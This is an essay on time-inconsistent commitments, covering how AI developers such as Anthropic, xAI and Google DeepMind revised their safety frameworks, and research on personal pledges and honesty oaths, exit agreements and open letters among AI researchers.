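Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best at the start but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem for government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and it applies just as well to companies.

Suppose a developer promises to pause for six months if it builds a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready. The promise immediately brings it 20 units of benefit in trust and new recruits. The developer sees a 25% chance of having to pause, and a pause would set it back 60 units. The expected loss is therefore 15 units, so the promise is worth making. Two years later, the developer builds such a model before its safeguards are ready. It has already received the 20 units of benefit, and pausing would now set it back 60. It rewrites the promise instead, because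 doing so loses it only 25 units of trust.

The developer may have been sincere when it made the promise. But people would have given the promise little credit if they had foreseen that the developer would rewrite it, so even the developer could gain from a way to make its promises binding. The problem is worse in practice because how much a developer loses by pausing depends on when it pauses. A model powerful enough to be dangerous is also one that customers want, and rivals are probably close to building their own.

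An unbreakable promise also has a drawback, because if the developer set its danger threshold in the wrong place, it would have to pause a harmless model and lose 60.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented example. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) made "a public commitment to a concrete framework" that would "evolve over time". The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for more capable models. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, was more emphatic, describing the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and noting that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

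The early revisions were smaller. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders. It made this change in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, which looks convenient, but it argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal the model.

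The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. The table compares the terms before and after, based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

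| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time | Anthropic promises delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Required at higher levels of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
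| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels, mostly undefined | A public "Roadmap" of specific goals, which are not binding |
| Reporting | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information |

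Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to achieve alone.

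The policy also argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

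Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more candid about the old terms. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that people generally understood them to mean Anthropic would need to protect its most capable models from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building models that capable within two years. He saw no way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much.

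Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted judgement. If finding that a model is dangerous would stop the company, its staff have a reason to find that it isn't. He still credits the policy with a partial success. Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons needed work from many departments, and he believes the company wouldn't have achieved them without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether they were worth all the effort. He concludes that a pledge works best when its goal is ambitious but achievable.

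### What critics said

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders felt Anthropic had broken its word. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

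The evidence supports the critics' view of what Anthropic led people to expect. Anthropic called a pause its policy's most notable feature, so it should have expected people to rely on it. The old policy contained an exception for cases where competitors were reckless, but only in a footnote.

Critics also worried about the effect on other developers. Williams and Freund point out that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now lower their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Their first reaction to the rewrite was negative, but they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow.

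On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic told investors that it had met the new policy's threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The nearest equivalent in the old policy was one of the levels that people thought required protection from state-backed attackers.

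Anthropic had redefined the threshold in April and again in July, making it harder to reach each time, and said that its newest released model probably had not met it. The sequence closely resembles the example of the developer that rewrites its promise, except that Anthropic acted before the promise came due and explained why. Later that month it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But Amodei called such steps voluntary and wrote only that the company hoped to formalise them over time.

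### Changes that companies don't mention

People who follow AI safety heard about the lost promise to pause, but smaller changes are easier to miss. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of 12 developers' safety frameworks, 43 in all, along with what each company had published about its revisions. Seven companies had at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments.

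For each commitment, Zhu asked whether it had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or appeared for the first time. A change counted as material if it affected one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold that triggers it
- who must act
- how strongly the company is bound, from "must" down to "may"
- what the company will disclose
- what happens as a result

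Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn of the change. If a company wrote that it had made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive", for example, the reader would know that some safeguard commitments had changed, but not which ones. He counted such cases as partly announced.

Eight of the revisions came with an account that Zhu could test in this way. These eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which the companies fully announced 36%, partly announced 34% and didn't mention 30%. Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Companies failed to fully announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment.

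The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If these count as strengthening, slightly less than half of all changes weakened commitments. Neither figure measures how much safety a company gained or lost, because a minor reporting duty counts as much as a promise to pause.

The method has other limits. Claude models did the first round of coding and most of the checks, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether the company had announced them. Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced, so the 30% that companies didn't mention at all is the more reliable figure. The result also depends on how changes are counted. When Zhu grouped them by section of the document, the share that companies had not fully announced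 fell from 64% to 49%. Leaving a change out of a summary also doesn't prove that a company meant to hide it, since the people who write summaries may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

Listing each change separately seemed to help, and publishing a redline, a copy that marks every edit, seemed to help more. Longer explanations did not help much. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines. It has done so for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0. It did not fully announce 58 of the 86 material changes in that version. For example, it never mentioned that it had removed a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

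Some companies also change a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files replaced this way, two of them with material changes. Two people who saved a framework at different times could therefore be arguing about different promises with the same name.

### xAI and Google DeepMind

The research group SaferAI, which gave the 12 frameworks a median score of 18%, had already found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). It warned that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its policy or retreated from it.

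xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date and released the new version in August. The table shows Zhu's counts for this and later revisions, with Anthropic's rewrite for comparison.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account published |
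| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account published |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 24 of 32 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 13 of 27 |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 58 of 86 |

xAI's August version was no simple retreat, because it strengthened or added as many commitments as it weakened. But the company explained none of this, so a reader had to compare the two documents line by line to find out.

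Google DeepMind explained its changes, but not always informatively. One of its thresholds had applied when AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The revision changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", removing both the number and the period. The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". An outsider could have tried to check the old threshold against published data, but under the new wording would first have to guess which rates count as historical. The next revision, in 2026, strengthened more commitments than it weakened and came with an itemised list of changes.

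### Clauses about less careful rivals

A developer can also include in a pledge the conditions for weakening it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

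Anthropic broadened its version of this clause over time. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version allowed it to do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

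Such clauses rest on the same argument as Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold, that holding back a model adds little safety once a rival has released a similar one. In the race game studied by Han and colleagues, developers that played safe only with others who had pledged did better than those that played safe regardless. METR, which helped develop the idea of these policies, also recommended some flexibility, but it wanted any company that used the exception to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

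Companies could follow one another in weakening their safeguards. Suppose three developers block 95%, 90% and 60% of dangerous requests. The first two could drop to 61% and still be more protective than the third. Each could also argue that it had barely changed the overall risk, since attackers would use the third company's model anyway. If they did weaken their safeguards, the third company would no longer be far behind and would have less reason to improve. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

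The starting point also matters, because companies know little about each other's safeguards. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's safeguards started at a high level and could fall if rivals did less. They now start lower and rise if rivals do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Safeguards are therefore weaker under the new rule than under the old one when nobody can tell what rivals are doing.

A clause about rivals can also strengthen a pledge. In the new policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it has made that effort, but the clause gives a company with a better safeguard some hope that others will copy it.

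### Leaving in the open

Twitter, now X, left the European code on disinformation in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. Thierry Breton, a European commissioner, announced the departure and added, "You can run but you can't hide," meaning that the Digital Services Act would apply to the platform from August whether or not it belonged to the code.

Twitter left the code after filing a thin report in February. It gave up any credit for membership, and its exit made clear that it was not following the code. A platform that stays and files thin reports for years can damage the code's reputation more than one that leaves. However, users lost the country-by-country figures that members must provide, and Twitter gave them no notice and no substitute.

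Google's change to its AI pledge was harder to see. In 2018, thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. Google then published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The pledge affected which contracts Google pursued. It let its Maven contract expire and withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles.

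In February 2025 Google removed the whole list. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, another Google executive, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. These commitments are much looser than a ban, since a weapon can be lawful and have a human operator.

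A company may reasonably change its mind about defence work after a war in Europe and seven years of progress in AI. But Google's 2018 pledge was partly a settlement with its staff, some of whom had presumably joined or stayed because of it. Google published the change and a general reason for it at the same time, without giving employees a chance to object while the old promise still applied.

### Telling learning from retreat

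The content of a revision seldom shows why a company made it. Anthropic may have lengthened its testing interval because of what it learned from rushed tests or to avoid missing another deadline, and it was probably some of both. The procedure for making changes is easier to judge, and a company can commit to one before it knows which promises will be hard to keep.

A delay before weaker terms apply has the most direct effect on time inconsistency. In the earlier example, a six-month pause costs 60, or 10 a month, and rewriting the promise costs 25. Suppose the developer has to obey the old terms for some months after it announces a rewrite:

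cost of rewriting = 25 + 10 × months of delay

If the delay is longer than three and a half months, rewriting the rule is worse for the developer than completing the full pause, so the developer keeps its promise. It can still correct a bad rule for the future, but it can't avoid a pause that is already due.

Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic released it. If weaker terms had required a year's notice, the old ones would still have applied when Anthropic announced in November that it had met its research threshold. But Anthropic might then have been slower to announce this, for the reason Karnofsky gives. A notice period works better if someone outside the company also judges whether it has crossed a threshold. METR did this when it found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed an early warning level.

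Advance notice lets staff, customers and other developers object before a decision is final, so it is useful even if a pledge's terms don't require a delay before changes take effect. Anthropic commits only to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. A month's notice of version 3.0 would have given critics time to propose alternatives, such as the minimum staffing that Williams and Freund suggested afterwards.

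People also need to know exactly what they are objecting to. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, and notes that a redline would do this automatically. European signers already have to supply a change log and Californian developers a justification, but a company can satisfy either requirement with a general description. Zhu found no fall in unannounced changes after the Californian law took effect, although he had only three revisions from before it and five from after. Anthropic has a better model for its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording and target date of goals the company has completed or meaningfully changed. Readers can see, for instance, that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, ahead of a January 2027 target.

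Stated reasons help most when each one supports a particular change. Anthropic's point about ambiguous tests is a good reason to change the tests or let outsiders decide unclear cases, but it doesn't by itself justify dropping the pause. The argument about competitors does, if one accepts it, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals. The main changes by 2026 were that the company had lost hope of government action and could see the threshold approaching at which its pledge would become expensive.

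Outside consent is the hardest safeguard to arrange because few suitable bodies exist. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer. But under the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy. Requiring the trust's approval for weaker terms would be a small further change, though the trust is part of Anthropic's structure. Members of a joint pledge could ask each other for consent, but as competitors they might be glad to loosen the terms for everyone.

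These safeguards should apply only to weaker terms, so that a company can introduce better ones immediately. That is difficult when one revision contains both. Anthropic could have started its Risk Reports in February and left its promise to pause in place for another year. Karnofsky considered a similar idea and rejected it, because staff would have had to work towards two sets of goals, and the people writing the reports would still have been under pressure to find that no threshold had been crossed. Those are real drawbacks, but a year would have given other developers time to say whether they would accept the same limits, the condition Anthropic said was missing.

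## Pledges made by individuals

A person who breaks a promise remembers making it, and that may be enough to change what she does. A company, by contrast, can drop a promise by publishing a new document, often after the people who wrote the old one have left. Psychologists explain the effect of personal promises partly by self-image. Most people want to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat mostly where they can find an excuse, and a promise removes some excuses. Someone who has just declared that she will report her full income can hardly tell herself that she misread the form. People also feel guilty about disappointing anyone who relied on them, and they worry about what others will think.

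Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) tested whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because others expect them to. Pairs of people exchanged messages, and then one of them decided whether to be generous to the other. Vanberg gave some of the deciders a new partner, who had received a promise from somebody else and didn't know about the switch. These partners expected generosity too, but deciders were less likely to honour another person's promise than their own. People therefore seem to care about keeping their own word, apart from what others expect.

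An individual's pledge covers her own conduct and still applies when she changes jobs. When a chief executive signs a pledge for a firm, the engineers who run the tests may not feel bound by it, since they may never have promised anything themselves. This is one reason firms' practices come to differ from their policies. However, an individual has no auditor or published framework, so outsiders usually can't tell whether she kept her pledge.

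### A test of 21 oaths

In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues tested honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants earned an average of 49p in a timed number-sorting task and then reported their earnings. The researchers taxed the reported amount at 35%, with the proceeds going to the Red Cross. Lying carried no penalty, so a person who had earned £1 kept 65p by reporting it honestly and the whole pound by reporting nothing.

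A control group took no oath. Everyone else saw one of 21 oaths before reporting, and could skip it, though only about 2% did. With an oath, people reported an average of 86.2% of their income, compared with 82.3% without one, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. The gain is small partly because most people were honest anyway. Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect, and the wording made a difference:

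| Oath | Share of income reported |
|---|---|
| None | 82.3% |
| Promises honesty "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% |
| Swears "upon my honor" | 84.5% |
| Plain promise to provide honest information in the study | 85.0% |
| Adds that most people think honest reporting is right | 87.0% |
| Adds that the study forbids misreporting | 89.4% |
| Promises honesty in reporting "my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% |

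The most effective oath named the act it covered. It reduced the share of people who lied from 31.3% to 18.5% and nearly halved the lost tax. Appeals to character or concern for others did little, which is surprising if promises work through self-image. One explanation is that nearly everyone can say "I am an honest person" and then slightly underreport their income without feeling dishonest. In Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior—If the Wording Is Right*, the behavioural economist Shaul Shalvi, who wasn't involved in the study, concludes that "subtle hints are not sufficient".

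The table makes the case for specific wording look stronger than it is. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Zickfeld and colleagues found no oath that was significantly better than the plain one. Nobody could predict which oaths would work best, and the researchers who had proposed and chosen them did no better than lay people at guessing their order. People who draft a code of conduct therefore probably shouldn't trust their instincts about which phrases will work.

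A typical participant could also gain only about 17p by lying, and had promised not to lie just a few minutes earlier. An engineer who has promised to report safety problems may have to keep that promise two years later, with a career at stake. The study can't show whether a promise would still affect behaviour under those conditions.

### The retracted study

Before this experiment, the best-known finding about honesty promises concerned where people sign. In *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (2012), Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Their evidence included more than 13,000 car insurance policies. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles, although a higher mileage could raise their premiums.

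The five researchers and two colleagues reported in 2020 that they couldn't reproduce the effect in larger experiments. The next year, the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. According to the figures, customers were about as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, yet none had driven more than 50,000. The journal retracted the paper. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them.

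Mazar and Ariely also co-authored the test of 21 oaths, with dozens of others. The team registered its plans in advance and published its data, so wary readers can check the work. The new study doesn't support the old claim about signing at the top rather than the bottom, because every oath came before the report. People did report slightly more when they took the oath just before reporting (87.4%) than when they took it before the sorting task (85.0%).

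There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. When the US government added an honesty promise to the top of an online form on which vendors report their sales, the median reported amount rose by $445, and the government collected an extra $1.59 million in fees in one quarter. But the trial compared a promise with no promise, so it did not test whether a promise works better at the top of the form than at the bottom.

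### Does a promise have to be free?

Many psychologists expect people to keep a promise more reliably if they chose to make it. In *Truth-telling under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019), people could sign a solemn oath to tell the truth before playing a game in which lying paid. The oath halved lying when the researchers called false statements lies, but had less effect when they used neutral language. People also took longer to decide under oath, which may mean the oath made lying harder.

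Unlike that experiment, *Are mandatory oaths effective in groups?* (Kingsuwankul, 2025) compared voluntary oaths with compulsory ones. Its 712 participants in Lyon watched a video of a die roll and reported the number, earning more for higher numbers up to five. In the main part, groups of three saw the same roll and chatted online for five minutes before each person reported. Some people took no oath, some had to take one, and others could choose whether to take one.

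In groups of three, more than 90% of people lied when there was no oath. A compulsory oath reduced lying by about 18 percentage points when each person's pay depended only on their own report. When the oath was voluntary, only 71% of people took it, but lying among everyone, including those who refused, was about 20 points lower than with the compulsory oath. When all three members had to report the same number to get paid, the compulsory oath had no reliable effect, presumably because an honest member would cost the other two money. Lying was about 19 points lower with the voluntary oath than with the compulsory one, though the evidence for this difference was weaker.

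Freedom to choose may not fully explain those extra 20 points. The sessions with voluntary oaths took place in 2024, while most of the others took place in 2021, and the 2024 participants were more honest to begin with. Before anyone had heard of an oath, about 31% of them lied when playing alone, compared with about half of the earlier participants. Kingsuwankul adjusted for this difference and still found that choice helped, but only among people who had been honest when playing alone. Their partners in the chat were also more likely to be honest, which may have given them an advantage because people in the experiment tended to follow their partners.

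Other experiments give less reason to think that compulsion makes a promise less effective. Davis and Jaber‐Lopez (2023), in *Do voluntary commitment mechanisms improve welfare?*, used a game in which people could produce wealth, guard it or take it from others. Those who chose to sign an oath behaved much like those who were required to. In another experiment on contributions to a common fund, compulsory statements of good conduct were more effective over time.

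Social pressure falls between free choice and compulsion. In *Pledges and how social influence shapes their effectiveness* (Koessler, 2022), people could pledge to contribute the amount that was best for the group to a common fund. When they knew that most of the others had pledged, they tended to pledge too. An organiser could encourage this by choosing whom to ask first based on their earlier behaviour. Pledging also changed the behaviour of people who hadn't cooperated before, so a promise made partly to fit in can still have an effect.

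Pressure clearly changes who signs, but there is little evidence that it also weakens the promise. None of these experiments threatened anyone with losing their job, however, and resentment may matter more when the stakes are that high.

Pressure also makes a signature less informative. Suppose 60 of 100 engineers would report a safety problem anyway, and 40 would not. If 80% of the first group and half of the second freely sign a pledge to report problems, 48 of the 68 signers, or 71%, would have reported one without the pledge. If the employer makes everyone sign, that share falls to 60%, the same as among all the engineers, so a signature no longer helps identify who would report a problem. A compulsory pledge could still lead more engineers to speak up.

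Some people don't respond to either kind of promise. *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) found that an oath in tax games reduced the number of partial liars but not of chronic liars. The test of 21 oaths was more hopeful, since the best oath roughly halved the share of people who reported no income, from 9.4% to 4.8%. But participants reported only once, so nobody knows how many of those who reported no income were habitual liars.

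### What scientists have promised

Scientists have sometimes promised to hold back from work they thought dangerous. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American biologists published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They promised to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from tumour viruses, and asked colleagues everywhere to do the same. About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its likely danger, but that the riskiest experiments should wait.

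Researchers seem to have generally respected the pause, although nobody inspected their laboratories. The promise was unusually easy to keep because it covered a few named experiments for a matter of months, and only a small number of laboratories, mostly run by people who knew each other, could do them. Most of the American laboratories also depended on the National Institutes of Health, which made the precautions a condition of funding in 1976 and required local committees to oversee them. Even then, a laboratory in San Francisco used a DNA carrier in early 1977 that the institutes had not yet certified, and the public learned of this only months later.

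The 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons has no end date. Its signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that select and attack people without human intervention. More than 2,000 individuals and over 150 organisations signed at the launch, and the number of individuals later passed 5,000. The Future of Life Institute publishes the names, but nobody checks what the signers work on.

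The pledge not to support autonomous weapons changes nothing for a professor of machine translation who would never have built one. It matters more for the few signers who might face a real choice, and for them the word "support" is hard to interpret. Demis Hassabis signed the pledge and later co-wrote Google's explanation for dropping its ban on weapons work. That didn't by itself break his promise, because a company can do military work without building autonomous weapons. But if Google sold an army a vision model that somebody else later put in a drone, honest readers could disagree about whether Hassabis had supported an autonomous weapon.

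In March 2024, more than 90 scientists signed a set of commitments on using AI to design proteins, and others joined later. Protein design could produce new medicines and vaccines, but also new toxins. The signers promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, to assess the risks of their software, and to report worrying practices. They also promised to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

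The promise to order DNA only from companies that screen orders is the most useful, because a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and that usually means ordering DNA. It also commits signers to one specific act, as the most effective honesty oath did. No organisation audits the signers, but a university could compare a laboratory's invoices with a list of companies that screen. It would be much harder to check whether a scientist had properly weighed the harms of a new design tool. However, someone who wants to make a toxin won't sign, so the companies still have to screen every order.

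Individuals also can't easily know what a promise will require them to give up. In *Making and breaking promises*, Koch and Lange (2026) found that people who were uncertain about the costs made rather conservative pledges to contribute to a common good. A review process led them to pledge more. Scientists who promise not to work on something may likewise prefer loose terms, since they can't foresee which grants or jobs they might have to turn down.

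### OpenAI's exit agreements

Companies also ask individuals to make promises, including to keep quiet. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or reveal that they had agreed. People who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

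After the report, Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company told former employees it wouldn't do so and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

Under the baseline test, OpenAI's threat to take back employees' equity was coercive, because the equity was pay for work they had already done and so belonged to them. Few employees seem to have known about the terms when they accepted the job, which weakens the defense that the company's documents allowed this. Extra severance pay in return for silence would have been an offer rather than a threat, since departing employees have no claim to that money.

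An agreement to stay silent can harm outsiders even when the person who signs it is paid fairly. Employees were the ones who knew whether OpenAI's safety team had received its promised computing power, and the exit agreements covered the kind of criticism they might have made. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter asking the companies not to enforce such agreements against people who raise concerns about risk. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. According to CoinGeek, the group argued that AI companies hold substantial information about the dangers of their models and have no duty to share it.

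### Letters that colleagues sign

An open letter can pressure people who would rather not sign. Business Insider reported that some OpenAI employees felt pressure from colleagues to sign the 2023 letter in which staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares was in doubt.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). They promised nothing about their own conduct, so the letter isn't strictly a pledge. The text quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, only asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "deliberately" setting AI's pace, although Deseret News (2026) describes the letter as a call to slow AI down until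 people can control it.

An Anthropic employee who saw Amodei's name on the list might have wondered whether anyone would notice if hers was missing. People do notice missing names. When another open letter about models whose weights anyone can download appeared that summer, the blogger Simon Willison wrote that Anthropic was "notably absent" from it. Letting individuals sign anonymously reduces the pressure to sign. According to Deseret News, at least a quarter of the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names, so a missing name didn't prove that someone had refused. Hundreds of people also signed without getting public credit.

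By the baseline test, a colleague's disappointment isn't coercive, because nobody is entitled to their colleagues' approval. But a manager who withheld an employee's earned promotion for not signing would be coercing her. Employees can't always tell whether refusing would only disappoint colleagues or also lead a manager to punish them, so an organiser who wants sincere signatures should keep the list from managers until it is complete.

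### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He says he doesn't judge those who stay, and admits that he once played down the risks so he could keep doing work he loved.

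Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, and told Time magazine that many of his colleagues had more or less accepted that the race would happen. But *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important members of staff who stayed publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Employees can evidently criticise the race without leaving, at least at Anthropic. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he left to join METR, where he can help evaluate the companies from outside.

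The main objection to Bengio's advice is that the most careful people would leave and less careful ones would replace them. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Whether a researcher should leave depends on what her replacement would do, what she could achieve elsewhere, and whether her employer acts on her warnings. A researcher who can delay an unsafe release gives up a lot by leaving, but one whose reports nobody reads gives up very little, and by staying she may even give the company a reputation for safety it hasn't earned.

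Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and, according to the letter, needs people. That is a reason to check his argument, but he doesn't hide the connection, and a non-profit that wants to hire safety researchers would naturally make this case.

His call puts moral pressure on people, especially former students who admire him, but it doesn't coerce them. Those who ignore it keep their jobs, their pay and their professional standing. It would be coercive if he refused to write a fair reference for a student who had joined OpenAI, because students can reasonably expect one from their supervisor.

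A single resignation rarely changes a company's plans, so it is hard for anyone to go first. Safety researchers could address this with a conditional pledge, in which each agrees to resign only if, say, 100 colleagues at the same company do so too. Nobody would lose a salary by resigning alone, and a company that learned of 90 signatures would have a reason to negotiate before the last ten arrived. The names would have to stay secret until the pledge had enough signatures, preferably held by somebody outside the company.
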